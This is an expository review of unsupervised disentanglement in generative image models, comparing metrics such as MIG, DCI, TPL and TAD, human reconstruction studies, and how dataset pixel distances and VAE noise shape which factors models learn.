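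Preferences for distinct changes and flexible forms of locality therefore remain in use, but the best methods combine other biases with stronger generators and don't use the rectangular masks or the PS loss. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025), a direct descendant of variation predictability, trains a model to make the differences between factors as large as possible. It reports higher MIG and DCI scores than β-VAE, FactorVAE and InfoGAN-CR on both dSprites and 3D Shapes. The competing models use the settings that gave the best disentanglement scores. Although training doesn't use the true factors, choosing these settings does, so someone with only unlabelled photographs couldn't do it.

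### Which score should one believe?

Which method ranks best can depend on the score. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DIP-VAE-II had the best DCI (0.867) and FactorVAE score (99.6%) on 3D Shapes. The β-VAE had the best MIG (0.169) and the best SAP, a score that resembles MIG but uses prediction accuracy instead of mutual information. FactorVAE had a MIG of only 0.071, whereas Ren and colleagues measured 0.434 for the same method and dataset. Each result in the 2025 comparison is an average over only three seeds, so chance may explain part of this gap, but a gap that large must also reflect differences in training or evaluation.

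*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) attributes some of the disagreement to competing definitions of disentanglement. The FactorVAE score mainly measures modularity (one factor per dimension), while MIG and SAP measure compactness (one dimension per factor).

The model in *From Core to Detail* (2026), a kind of normalising flow, spreads each hue factor in 3D Shapes evenly over two latent dimensions. This is a sensible way to describe a colour wheel, since a single number would have to jump between the last hue and the first. The model scores below three VAEs on MIG, which counts the split as entanglement, but one version of it ranks first on DCI, with 0.52 against 0.42 for β-TCVAE.

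On dSprites, another version of this model had a FactorVAE score of 81% (2), compared with 78% (7) for β-TCVAE. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the 2021 ones, but they don't suggest that dSprites has become easy the way 3D Shapes has for the best diffusion models.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, argue that a model can score well while still being entangled. They identify two problems:

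- Most scores match each factor to its most informative dimension separately, so two factors can end up with the same dimension. Suppose one dimension predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, and a second is pure noise. If the second dimension learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, MIG, DCI and SAP all fall, although Mahon and colleagues consider the new model closer to the goal. One could defend the lower scores, since information about shape is now in two places.
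- Scores that examine one dimension at a time can miss information hidden in a combination. Suppose two dimensions are each 0 or 1 at random, and the object is a square when they match and a circle when they differ. Neither dimension alone reveals the shape, but together they determine it.

To test for hidden information, they trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the whole code, then removed the dimension that best matched each factor. For β-TCVAE, the removal lowered accuracy by only 8.1 percentage points on 3D Shapes, from 99.9%, and by 31.3 points on dSprites, from 86.2%. Most of the information about a factor was therefore also available elsewhere in the code, especially on 3D Shapes.

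They also tested whether models can recognise new combinations of familiar properties. They removed all images with a particular pair of properties, such as one shape and one size, trained a VAE and a classifier on the rest, and measured how often the classifier identified both properties in the removed images. After correcting for guessing, the accuracy for β-TCVAE was zero on dSprites and 17.7% on 3D Shapes, compared with 99.9% on 3D Shapes images removed at random.

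This test may be too harsh on the codes, because the classifier itself could learn that the missing combination never occurs. Mahon and colleagues repeated it with a linear classifier, which is less able to learn such a rule, and the results were usually worse. But linear classifiers also did poorly on dSprites when no combinations were missing, so their failure here is hard to interpret. A model trained with labels also failed on the new combinations.

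Zhu and colleagues reported only the FactorVAE score for their model on dSprites and 3D Shapes, but models with similar FactorVAE scores can differ greatly in how well they separate the factors. FDAE and EncDiff both have nearly perfect FactorVAE scores on 3D Shapes, but their DCI scores are 0.762 and 0.952. The combined model's FactorVAE score of 92% therefore doesn't show how much information about each factor is scattered across the model's other dimensions.

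## Do they find factors that people recognise in photographs of faces?

CelebA and FFHQ have no known factors, so researchers use scores that need no labels, compare the latent dimensions with CelebA's attribute labels, or look at the images.

### Adding the biases to InfoGAN

Zhu and colleagues started with InfoGAN and added the PS loss, the spatial masks of the SC module, or both. They trained each version on CelebA faces at 128 × 128 pixels and on FFHQ faces at 512 × 512. Lower is better for all three measures.

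| Model | CelebA: TPL | CelebA: PPL | CelebA: FID | FFHQ: TPL | FFHQ: PPL | FFHQ: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 10.9 | 43.6 | 6.0 | 33.4 | 142.7 | 11.0 |
| With PS loss | 8.5 | 34.3 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 139.6 | 13.8 |
| With masks | 9.9 | 44.1 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 136.5 | 16.4 |
| With both | 8.1 | 38.9 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 120.1 | 13.5 |

Traversal Perceptual Length (TPL), which adds up the perceptual change along the latent axes, was lowest with both the PS loss and the masks. On CelebA, the PS loss alone cut TPL by 22% and the masks alone by 9%, but on FFHQ the loss cut it by 8% and the masks by 39%. Each number is a single reported value, so a small difference such as 8.5 against 8.1 could be chance, but the effect of the masks on FFHQ is large.

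Perceptual Path Length (PPL) gives a different ranking on CelebA, where the model with only the PS loss did best. Zhu and colleagues suggest that using the masks trades some smoothness for alignment between simple variations and the latent axes. This is possible, since PPL does not depend on the direction of the axes, but the explanation assumes that TPL measures alignment correctly.

TPL's bias towards blurry images probably doesn't explain the improvement on CelebA, where FID hardly changed. On FFHQ, FID rose from 11.0 to 13.5 with both additions, so lost detail may account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight of the PS loss in the combined FFHQ model from 0.01 to 0.001, FID worsened to 23.7, but TPL rose to 20.3 instead of falling.

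Another possible explanation is that fewer dimensions passed TPL's threshold for being active, but the comparison doesn't list how many did in each model.

### What the dimensions control

In the latent traversals of the combined model, Zhu and colleagues identify dimensions for head azimuth (turning sideways), head elevation (tilting), smile, fringe, hair colour, gender and background. The FFHQ model also has dimensions for subtler properties, such as hair thickness and style.

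The masks roughly match these names. For example, the masks for hair cover the upper part of the image. This is some evidence that the names are right, but a mask over the hair is compatible with many changes to it, including a mixture of colour, length and style.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the traversals with those of two earlier GANs. InfoGAN-CR changed the lighting together with the smile. VPGAN, their own earlier model, seemed to find the same factors as the new model but produced worse images.

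A stricter test is to move an attribute from one face to another. Zhu and colleagues generated two sets of faces with the FFHQ model and copied selected latent dimensions from a face in one set to a face in the other. If the smile dimension is disentangled, the second face should gain the smile and otherwise stay the same. In the examples, this worked for background, azimuth, smile, fringe and skin colour.

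Copying hats worked less well. In one row of examples, copying the hat dimensions produced hats that varied in style and colour from face to face. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few kinds of hat. The model had arguably learned "wearing a hat", but not how to specify a particular hat independently of the face underneath.

The evidence for all these factors is a set of example images, and the researchers named the factors themselves. They didn't ask other people to name them, so it's unclear how often an outsider would agree.

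### Why a better TPL is not enough

TPL can't show whether people would recognise the factors. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to make simple changes in limited regions, and TPL is low when the images change little along the latent axes. The lower TPL therefore suggests that training had roughly the intended effect. We can conclude that the dimensions are also more interpretable only if we assume that simple axes are interpretable, which is what the experiment was supposed to test.

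For example, suppose a CelebA model has a smile dimension with a length of 2. Replacing it with a dimension of length 0.5 that slightly darkens part of one cheek would lower TPL by 1.5. The score would improve even though the model had swapped a factor that people recognise for one they would not name. If the cheek dimension had a length below 0.3, the threshold for CelebA, TPL would fall by the full 2.

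The argument is only partly circular, because the PS loss depends on a recogniser while TPL uses VGG16, so training doesn't minimise TPL directly. TPL also agreed fairly well with label-based scores for VAEs on dSprites, at least among models with enough active dimensions. However, those VAEs weren't trained to make local or simple changes, and a measure that works for ordinary models can become less reliable for models trained for something close to what it measures. Results on drawings of flat shapes are also a poor guide to results on photographs. Zhu and colleagues themselves call TPL a rough measure.

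### Predictable changes in faces

The same problem affects VPGAN, the 2020 model that rewards the generator when a recogniser can tell which dimension changed. Zhu and colleagues evaluated it on CelebA with their variation predictability (VP) metric, which tests how well a new classifier learns the same task from few examples. For faces, they trained the classifier on 1,000 image pairs and used its accuracy on 9,000 others as the score.

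| Model | VP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| InfoGAN | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| VPGAN, code enters at one layer | 64.5 | 32.8 |
| VPGAN, code enters at several layers | 70.3 | 56.9 |
| FactorVAE | 75.0 | 73.9 |

VPGAN beat InfoGAN by a wide margin, but its training task was nearly the same as the test. Raising the weight on predictability from 0.001 to 0.1 added about 6 points, and feeding the code into several layers of the generator, with that weight held fixed, added about as much.

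FactorVAE got the highest score without any reward for predictability. But its images were very blurry, and Zhu and colleagues found that its smile dimension also changed skin texture. In this table, every increase in the VP score comes with a worse FID. Blurry images contain fewer irrelevant details, so a classifier may learn the changes more easily from few examples. But poor images don't guarantee a good score. An InfoGAN with a stronger reward for informative codes was worse on both measures, with a VP score of 25.3 and an FID of 43.3.

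Zhu and colleagues identified ten factors in VPGAN by eye: azimuth, elevation, smile, fringe, hair colour, makeup, gender, brightness, saturation and lighting. They found eight in InfoGAN, which lacked separate dimensions for makeup and elevation. InfoGAN also combined smile with elevation in one dimension and with azimuth in another. Nearly all the factors appeared in VPGAN with 25 to 30 latent dimensions, but with fewer than 15, some were missing or entangled.

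### Checking against CelebA's labels

Researchers can test a model against CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes without assuming that simple changes are interpretable. They train the model without these labels and use them only afterwards, for the test. Yeats, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced a score for this test, Total AUROC Difference (TAD), in *NashAE*.

AUROC measures how well a single number detects an attribute. If a dimension has an AUROC of 0.9 for smiling, a randomly chosen smiling face has a higher value on it than a randomly chosen unsmiling face 90% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. The direction doesn't matter, so a dimension that is always lower for smiling faces is just as good as one that is always higher. To calculate TAD, one takes these steps:

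1. Remove attributes that are too closely related to others. In the version that *From Core to Detail* describes, no other attribute may provide more than 20% of the information needed to determine the one in question.
2. Calculate the AUROC of every latent dimension for every remaining attribute.
3. Keep the attributes that at least one dimension detects with an AUROC of 0.75 or more. These count as captured.
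4. For each captured attribute, subtract the second-highest AUROC from the highest, and add up the differences.

If the best dimension for smiling has an AUROC of 0.9 and the next best has 0.6, smiling adds 0.3 to the TAD score. If both have 0.9, smiling adds nothing, so TAD, like MIG, penalises models that encode the same factor in more than one dimension.

The total can exceed 1 because each attribute can contribute up to 0.5. A score near 1 could come from two attributes that the model isolates perfectly or from many that it isolates moderately well. The number of captured attributes therefore matters too, and *Diffusion Bridge AutoEncoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024) uses it as a companion measure.

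Yeats and colleagues compared several models with 32 latent dimensions. Their own model, NashAE, is an autoencoder with extra networks that try to predict each dimension from all the others. The encoder learns to make this impossible, so the bias is towards independence. These are the averages over three runs, using the setting with the highest TAD for each method:

| Model | TAD | Attributes captured |
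|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.235 | 5.33 |
| FactorVAE | 0.285 | 3 |
| β-VAE | 0.351 | 2.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.446 | 4.33 |
| NashAE | 0.543 | 5 |

The ordinary autoencoder captured the most attributes, but still only about five of the 40. Its best dimension for each attribute was better than the second best by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.11 for NashAE.

Yeats and colleagues also generated traversals for the dimensions with the highest AUROC. In the ordinary autoencoder, changing such a dimension sometimes made no meaningful difference to the face or produced odd distortions. A dimension can therefore detect an attribute well without being useful for controlling it. TAD measures only detection, so a high score doesn't show that someone could use the dimensions to edit faces.

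### Newer models

Scores on this test have risen considerably with diffusion models and flow matching. Jun, Park and colleagues (2024) reported a TAD of 0.954 for their model, DyGA, in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*. DyGA scored 0.905 in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, slightly below that paper's new flow model. The table combines results from the two papers, with standard deviations in brackets.

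| Model | TAD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.088 (0.043) | 99.8 |
| FactorVAE | 0.137 (0.043) | 96.3 |
| FDAE | 0.275 (0.104) | 18.8 |
| InfoDiffusion | 0.299 (0.006) | 23.6 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 (0.010) | 18.2 |
| EncDiff | 0.638 (0.008) | 14.8 |
| DyGA, 2026 comparison | 0.905 (0.021) | 12.1 |
| Flow-matching model | 0.913 (0.012) | 7.8 |

*Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) also reports better TAD and FID scores than InfoDiffusion and DisDiff. The β-VAE score of 0.088 is a quarter of what Yeats and colleagues measured with their best setting, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. The two leading models are too close to rank, but both do much better than DisDiff.

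DyGA's main bias is towards clustered values, rather than locality or simplicity. After each pass through the training data, it groups the values of each latent unit (a short vector in this model) into clusters. During further training, it moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster. Jun and colleagues want colours such as "red" and "blue" to be clearly separate, with few ambiguous cases between them. They acknowledge that clusters are less suited to continuous properties. CelebA's labels are all yes-or-no, so TAD may suit this model better than a test of head pose would.

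DyGA also randomly blanks some of the connections that carry details of the noisy image through the diffusion model, which makes the model rely more on the latent code. On MPI3D-toy, a dataset of computer-rendered robotic-arm images, the clusters alone raised DCI from 0.586 to 0.626, the blanking alone raised it to 0.615, and both together raised it to 0.627. Jun and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for CelebA.

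The flow-matching model is closer to the 2021 proposal, and Dacheng Tao worked on both. It describes an image with 20 vectors. At each position, a softmax gives each vector a share of the predicted change from noise to image, so the shares form soft masks that add up to 1. An extra loss penalises overlap between the resulting components:

average over pairs i ≠ j of [cos(mᵢ × v, mⱼ × v)]²,

where v is the predicted change over the whole feature map, mᵢ is the mask for vector i, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for components that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose there are only two positions, and v has the same size at both. If two vectors each have masks of (0.5, 0.5), the penalty is 1. With masks of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is about 0.05, and with (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0. Because masks are never negative, the only way to remove the penalty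 is to separate them spatially.

These masks only divide credit for a change that all the vectors have already influenced, because the shares always add up to the same total. Unlike the rectangles of Zhu and colleagues, they don't directly prevent a vector from changing the rest of the image. The penalty helped on three rendered datasets. Without it, DCI fell from 0.977 to 0.946 on 3D Shapes and from 0.710 to 0.637 on MPI3D-toy. But there is no such comparison for CelebA, so we can't tell how much of the 0.913 comes from locality.

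None of these TAD comparisons includes the models with rectangular masks or the PS loss. A low score for those models could also be unfair, because CelebA has no labels for azimuth, elevation or the direction of the light, so isolating these factors wouldn't raise the score. The labels also can't show whether people understand the remaining dimensions. Yang and colleagues, who developed DisDiff, warn that the factors their method learns from natural images may be hard for people to interpret. They suggest using CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to guide the model towards concepts that people have words for.

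### Asking people to rebuild an image

The most direct test is to give people the latent dimensions and see whether they can use them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed such a task in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants see a starting image and a target, both from the same generator, and a slider for each latent dimension. They try to make the starting image match the target by moving the sliders, and the image changes immediately as they do. If the sliders have clear meanings, a participant who sees that the target is, say, larger and further left can tell which two sliders to move.

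Ross and colleagues used three datasets, none of which contains faces: dSprites, MNIST and Sinelines. Sinelines contains curves that combine a straight line with a wave, with five known factors, including the slope of the line and the frequency of the wave. For dSprites and Sinelines, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a generator controlled by the true factors. For MNIST, which has no known factors, they compared five models, including an InfoGAN and a β-TCVAE. Another β-TCVAE was trained with digit labels, so participants could choose the digit directly.

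Ross and colleagues ran the main experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 15 people in each group. On dSprites and Sinelines, each person tried all three models, with five targets per model. On MNIST, each person tried one model with seven targets. The image had to match the target by 90% on the first two datasets and 75% on MNIST, and participants could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. The researchers recorded how many targets people completed, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how large the errors were along the way. Participants also rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

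| Dataset | Model with five dimensions | DCI | Targets completed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
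| MNIST | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On dSprites and Sinelines, people completed more targets when the DCI score was higher, which is useful evidence that disentanglement scores measure something people can use. But the two VAEs had the same DCI score, and people found the one for dSprites much harder. This may be because two of its dimensions moved the shape diagonally, which one participant who described their thoughts aloud found confusing. This is only one person's comment, and the movement was also curved, but it suggests that rotated axes are hard for people to use even when those axes separate position from other properties.

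The MNIST results are less certain. The five-dimensional autoencoder and the five-dimensional model with digit labels differed greatly in completed targets, but this difference missed the strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 tests. The difference in errors along the way met the threshold. They also excluded people who completed no MNIST targets, which in a ten-dimensional version removed 58% of the participants who tried the autoencoder but only 12% of those who tried the model with digit labels. The remaining participants completed 35% and 71% of the targets, respectively, and the difference would probably have been larger without the exclusions.

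People can complete the task without understanding the sliders, by moving each one until the match stops improving. To check for this, Ross and colleagues asked ten students to think aloud and to name the dimensions of three MNIST models. The students used this trial-and-error strategy mainly when the sliders made no sense. They rarely found names for the autoencoder's dimensions. For the digit-label model, several students independently chose similar names, such as rotation and thickness. Their names for the ordinary β-TCVAE's dimensions were less consistent.

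Another experiment casts doubt on the usual evidence for faces. Ross and colleagues showed people either latent traversals or groups of example images and asked them whether a dimension had a low, medium or high value in a new image. Neither method reliably distinguished the models. On Sinelines, people who saw the examples did better with the autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%). In interviews, participants said that they looked for similar pictures without working out what the dimension did. Some true factors were also hard to judge because a rotation close to 0 degrees looks the same as one close to 360.

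This result shows that people can make sense of a row of pictures without understanding the dimension behind it. It doesn't discredit the face traversals of Zhu and colleagues, because guessing a value is different from naming a factor.

Ross and colleagues didn't test the spatial masks or the PS loss, and Zhu and colleagues report no experiment with outside participants. Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people to judge directions in pretrained GANs, but their method rewards recognisable changes without restricting where they occur.

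The slider task would be a natural way to compare the four versions of InfoGAN in the face experiments. However, the face models have 25 or 30 dimensions, and Ross and colleagues warn that dozens of sliders could overwhelm people. They suggest letting participants label or group the sliders, or use only some at a time. Deciding when two faces match is also harder than comparing black-and-white shapes. Even on MNIST, eight of the ten students complained that the match percentage didn't reflect how similar the digits looked. A perceptual distance might work better for faces, but one that uses VGG16 could miss a difference in colour saturation. If people completed no more targets with the masks and the PS loss than with plain InfoGAN, the lower TPL would be weak evidence of interpretability.

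## How much of the success belongs to the dataset?

An ordinary β-VAE has no built-in preference for local or simple changes, yet it scored 91% on 3D Shapes, about the same as Zhu and colleagues' model. By the impossibility theorem, it can't have relied on independence alone. Michlo, Klein and James (2022) argue in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* that the images explain most of this result. In the standard datasets, images with similar factors also tend to have similar pixels, and a VAE arranges its latent code according to differences in pixels.

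### Perceived distance

A VAE can lower its loss by giving similar images nearby codes, because its codes are noisy. The model draws each image's code from a range, and the KL term widens these ranges until those of different images overlap. The decoder then sometimes rebuilds the wrong image, but this adds little to the loss if the two images have similar pixels.

Michlo and colleagues define the perceived distance between two images as the reconstruction loss for producing one in place of the other. With the usual mean squared error, this is

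d(a, b) = average over all pixels i of (aᵢ − bᵢ)².

Every pixel in dSprites is 0 or 1, so the perceived distance is the share of the 4,096 pixels that differ. For each factor, the table gives averages over at least 50,000 pairs of images that differ only in that factor.

| What differs | Perceived distance | Pixels that differ, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.058 | 238 |
| Vertical position | 0.057 | 233 |
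| Scale | 0.025 | 102 |
| Shape | 0.022 | 90 |
| Orientation | 0.017 | 70 |
| Random pair of images | 0.075 | 307 |

Christopher Burgess and co-authors had earlier found that VAEs learn the factors in much the same order when training gradually lets more information into the code: position first, then scale, shape and orientation. The order also fits the β-VAEs with a high β that encoded only position and scale.

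Perceived distance also helps order the values of a factor. A heart moved one step still covers most of its old pixels, while one moved five steps covers fewer. Cars3D, a set of car images, lacks this property for some factors, and VAEs generally do worse on it.

### Three moving squares

If this explanation is right, a VAE should fail on a dataset with obvious factors but uninformative pixel distances. Michlo and colleagues built such a dataset, XYSquares. Each 64 × 64 pixel image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 × 8 pixels. Each square can take eight horizontal and eight vertical positions, spaced 8 pixels apart, which gives six factors and 8⁶ = 262,144 images. A person watching a traversal would immediately see a square moving across or down.

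When the red square moves, 64 red values fall from 1 to 0 and 64 others rise from 0 to 1. An image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, so the perceived distance is 128/12,288, or 0.0104. Because neighbouring positions don't overlap, pixel distance depends on how many squares have moved, but not on how far or in which direction. Shuffling the 64 positions of a square would not change any distance.

Michlo and colleagues trained two models on these images, a β-VAE and Ada-GVAE. Ada-GVAE receives pairs of images that may share some factors, estimates which latent dimensions should be the same for both, and averages those dimensions across the pair. Across eight values of β and two code sizes, both models' best MIG and DCI scores were far below those on the usual datasets, even though Ada-GVAE's weak supervision should make the task easier.

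They then moved the grid positions closer together, keeping eight along each axis. The number of values that change when a square moves along one axis follows from how much its old and new positions overlap:

| Spacing | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 pixels | 32 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 1 pixel | 16 | 32 | 64 | 112 |

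Disentanglement improved as the spacing between positions shrank. At a spacing of 1 pixel, every further step changes more pixel values, so the order of the positions is visible in the pixels. At 7 pixels, adjacent positions overlap by a single column, which is enough to work out the order in principle. But the noise in the code seldom confuses images of adjacent positions, so the model gets little benefit from the overlap.

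The original spacing also became learnable when Michlo and colleagues changed the loss instead of the images:

loss = error(x, x̂) + 3,969 × error(blur(x), blur(x̂)),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the error is the mean squared error. The blur replaces each value with the average over a window of 63 × 63 pixels. Two positions of a square are at most 56 pixels apart, so their blurred versions always overlap, and the overlap shrinks with distance. The first term remains because the decoder still has to draw sharp squares. The weight of 3,969, which is 63², offsets the faintness of the blurred images. Both models then separated the factors much better.

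The two experiments make a good case that pixel distance matters, since the six factors stayed the same throughout. One supporting argument is weaker. Michlo and colleagues take the fact that random pairs in dSprites are further apart than pairs that differ in one factor as a sign that the factors suit the reconstruction loss. But random pairs usually differ in several factors, so they should be further apart in almost any dataset. In XYSquares, they are three times as far apart as pairs that differ in one factor (0.0308 against 0.0104), yet VAEs fail on that dataset.

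The blur also worked because the researchers knew the factors were positions. They conclude that better disentanglement will require someone to tailor the distance to the task, which is a form of supervision.

### Why the axes line up

Perceived distance alone can't explain why latent dimensions align with factors, because rotating a latent code leaves all distances within it unchanged. A VAE could place similar images close together and still mix several factors in one dimension. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute the alignment to the encoder adding noise to each dimension separately.

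Suppose that in the coloured room, changing the wall colour by one unit changes the image by 10, because the wall is large, while the same change in floor colour changes it by 1. The damage from noise is each dimension's squared effect times its noise variance, summed over the dimensions. The KL term roughly fixes the product of the variances, say at 0.0001, but the VAE can divide the noise between the dimensions in any way that keeps this product.

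| Effects of wall and floor | Latent dimensions | Squared effects | Best noise variances | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | a, b | 100 and 1 | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 and 1 | u, v | 50.5 and 50.5 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 and 1 | a, b | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 1 | u, v | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |

Blending makes the damage five times as large when the effects are unequal, because the unblended code can put most of the noise where it does little harm. If the effects are equal, blending adds no damage, which fits the rotated grids that Watters and colleagues found for circles, since moving a circle sideways changes as many pixels as moving it down.

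Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Zietlow and colleagues prove that a linear VAE, under a simplified version of its objective, finds the same axes. A nonlinear VAE seems to do something similar around each image, although the formal results for that case are weaker. If the local directions of greatest variation match the true factors, the VAE disentangles them. Simon and colleagues likewise attribute VAEs' success to independent dimensions combined with this local effect of the noise. Normalising flows also favour independent dimensions, so independence can't explain why VAEs in particular tend to disentangle.

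### Small changes that break disentanglement

Zietlow and colleagues tested this by changing the local directions of variation in dSprites and 3D Shapes while keeping the factors:

1. Train a β-VAE several times and keep the runs with the best and worst MIG.
2. Train another network to draw a faint pattern for each image from its true factor values. Add the pattern to the image. No pixel may change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
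3. Adjust the patterns so that the altered images become easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. Both encoders stay fixed and still receive the original images.
4. Alter the whole dataset and train new models on it.

Each altered image still shows the same object with the same factor values. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. These are the average MIG scores over ten seeds:

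| Model | dSprites: original | dSprites: altered | dSprites: noise | 3D Shapes: original | 3D Shapes: altered | 3D Shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

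On 3D Shapes, the alterations lowered the β-VAE's score almost to 0.06, the score of an ordinary autoencoder, whose axes have no particular reason to match the factors. Random noise did not cause such a drop. On the FactorVAE metric, the alterations lowered the β-VAE's score from 80% to 54%, while noise alone lowered it to 71%. The dSprites results are less clear, and noise lowered the FactorVAE model's score more than the alterations did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary so little that noise hides weak factors such as orientation.

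The alterations didn't affect PCL, the only disentangling method in the table that isn't a VAE. But PCL assumes its images come from a sequence in time, so its result doesn't show that a method can succeed with unordered images. SlowVAE also uses sequences, and the alterations still made it perform worse.

Stronger regularisation brought back some of the lost performance, but only in models that had started to drop factors.

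The entangled models also make it harder to select models without labels. In a few hand-picked examples from Zietlow and colleagues, different runs blended wall colour and orientation in much the same way. Two latent dimensions formed a plane in which the angle gave the colour and the distance from the centre gave the orientation. Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking would reward this agreement between runs.

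Zietlow and colleagues optimised the alterations to favour an entangled code, so the alterations are a worst case. The results show that a VAE's success depends on a property of the images that has little to do with which factors a person can see. The researchers leave open how often photographs have that property.

### Colour in photographs

Colour offers some evidence about the dataset's role when the images are photographs. In natural scenes, the brightness of a point is roughly uncorrelated with its position on a red–green scale and on a blue–yellow scale. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, trained autoencoders on natural images with three latent channels, each a grid of numbers. When they changed a whole grid at once, they found that one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opposing colours.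 So the data favoured a description close to the axes of early human colour vision, rather than RGB or HSV.

This is encouraging, because a bias that comes from natural images may match human perception if human vision has adapted to the same images. But the match was much less clear in the 4- to 32-channel VAEs of five image generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. A single channel usually changed a mixture of colours, different channels sometimes had similar effects, and large changes also altered edges and textures. Santamaria and colleagues could still extract the three colour axes, but they had to measure the colour changes and apply a method like PCA.

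The three-channel result also held for a plain autoencoder, which has no noise in its code, so noise alone can't explain the result.

### How finely should a model divide the data?

Besides favouring some axes, a model also favours factors of a certain fineness. β-TCVAE penalises any dependence between single latent dimensions, so it encourages factors that fit into one number each. *Disentangling Granularity* relaxes this by penalising dependence only between groups of dimensions. With groups of two, the penalty is

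KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁, z₂) × q(z₃, z₄) × …),

where q is the distribution of codes over the dataset. The dimensions within a group can depend on each other, so together they can hold a more complicated factor. The paper defines granularity as the group size divided by the largest size allowed. A code of 12 dimensions allows groups of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so pairs have a granularity of 2/6. Groups of 1 give the ordinary β-TCVAE.

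Across more than 100,000 trained models, the granularity that gave the best value of the VAE objective fell as the networks grew, then rose again. The proposed explanation is that a small network can't fit a complete feature into one dimension, while a very large one learns features too complex for a single bell curve, so larger groups help in both cases. Models with small groups tended to separate simpler features and models with large groups more complex ones, although this is based on looking at generated images.

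On 3D Shapes and Cars3D, the grouped model also had higher MIG scores than the standard VAEs, but its scores varied more. Part of that variation comes from testing several granularities, a setting that someone has to choose.

Zhu and colleagues make a similar choice without discussing it in these terms. Their masks and PS loss treat each latent dimension separately, as a group of one. This suits a property like smiling better than a circular one like hue or a compound one like ageing.

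### Do these results apply to GANs?

None of these experiments tested a GAN with masks or the PS loss, and the explanations for VAEs don't directly apply to one. The recogniser of Zhu and colleagues reconstructs the latent code, not the image, so their training has no pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error. It also has no encoder noise that would favour the directions of greatest variation. The patterns that made the β-VAE fail might not affect such a model.

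XYSquares would probably still be difficult. Each square can appear anywhere, so its mask would have to cover the whole frame, as in dSprites. The PS loss can reach zero for any code that the recogniser can recover, including one that shuffles the positions of a square. The network's architecture might favour the natural order of positions. But a generator that moves a square smoothly passes through positions that never occur in the data, and the discriminator would penalise those.

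The masks also depend on features appearing in similar positions across the dataset. A mask that stays in roughly the same place works for a fringe because the faces in FFHQ are aligned so that foreheads appear near the top. In 3D Shapes, the object always stands in the middle of the room. Shifting each face by a random amount would preserve the smile, fringe and hair colour but remove much of what the masks rely on. Zhu and colleagues report no such test.

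### Where the perceptual distance comes from

The argument of Michlo and colleagues applies more directly to Traversal Perceptual Length (TPL), because TPL is itself a sum of distances. It replaces pixel distance with distance between VGG16 features, which may well work better on something like XYSquares because VGG16 combines information from neighbouring positions, somewhat as the blur does. But using VGG16 is also a choice about which images count as similar, and that choice depends on the categories in ImageNet, the labelled photographs VGG16 was trained on.

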